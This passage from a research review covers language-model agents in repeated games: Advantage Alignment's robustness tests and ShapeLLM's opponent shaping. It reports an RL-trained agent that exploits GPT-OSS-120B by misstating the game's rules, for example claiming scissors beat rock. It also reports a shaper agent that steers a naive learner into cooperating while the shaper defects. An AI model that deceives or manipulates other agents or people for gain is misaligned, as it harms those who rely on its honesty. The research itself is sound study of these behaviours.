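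The added term was essential, since all runs became greedy when Piche and colleagues set β to 0 but kept the other changes. This test matters because Lee and colleagues had failed to reproduce the method's IPD result with small policies. Playing against older versions was also necessary in Split No-Comm, as was comparing similar games in Trust-and-Split. A simple instruction to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the IPD but didn't produce reliable cooperation in either division game.

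To look for weaknesses, Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents against opponents that no longer learned. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Some of the agent's messages misstated the rules, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and left more coins for the exploiter. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had a similar result.

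The same kind of training failed to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents. On average over eight runs, the new agent gained no advantage and shifted to cooperating, which is the most profitable response to a partner that reciprocates. This is good evidence of robustness, but it covers only one way of searching for exploits. GPT-OSS-120B might also have resisted exploitation with a higher reasoning effort.

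Advantage Alignment also has practical limits. It needs the other agent's advantages during training, which a competing company might not share, though the finished agent doesn't need them. When Piche and colleagues tried the Qwen settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to write malformed answers.

### One language model steering another

Advantage Alignment trains both agents to reciprocate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models and trains one agent to influence how another learns. Both players start as copies of the small model Gemma-2-2b and choose each move by producing a single letter.

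A naive learner plays 20-round games and updates after each game. The shaper updates only after five games, so its total payoff includes the effects of its moves on the learner's updates. Both agents' prompts contain the last round's moves, but the shaper's also contains a running count of every outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", which carries over between games. The shaper can therefore detect that the learner is changing without seeing the learner's parameters.

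The researchers tested the trained pairs over 100 games. In their IPD, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| IPD with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary IPD, the shaper ended up defecting in nearly every round while the learner kept cooperating. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Like the naive learners that M-FOS exploited, the learner earned less than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. These payoffs are from the end of training and don't show how long a partner that went on learning would keep cooperating.

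The result didn't depend on the partner starting out cooperative. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the letters that stood for the moves to produce learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper averaged at least 3.95 against each of them. Seeing the counts from the current game wasn't enough by itself, since a naive learner that could see them still ended in mutual defection.

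The same method led to joint gains when the shaper's payoffs favored them. In the second version of the IPD, mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3, while its partner's payoffs stayed the same. Two naive learners with these payoffs still defected, but the shaper brought its partner to almost full cooperation. Excluding the bonus, the shaper's payoff was about 3, so the two shared the original gains almost equally. In the stag hunt, which rewards coordination without a bonus, 90% of naive pairs learned to hunt hare, whereas every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag.

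Garcia Segura and colleagues found that rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, which would seem a more natural way to make it cooperative, changes the equilibrium. If the partner defects, the pair gets 4 in total when the shaper cooperates and only 2 when the shaper also defects. A shaper rewarded only for the total therefore does better by continuing to cooperate with a defector, and the partner has no incentive to stop defecting.
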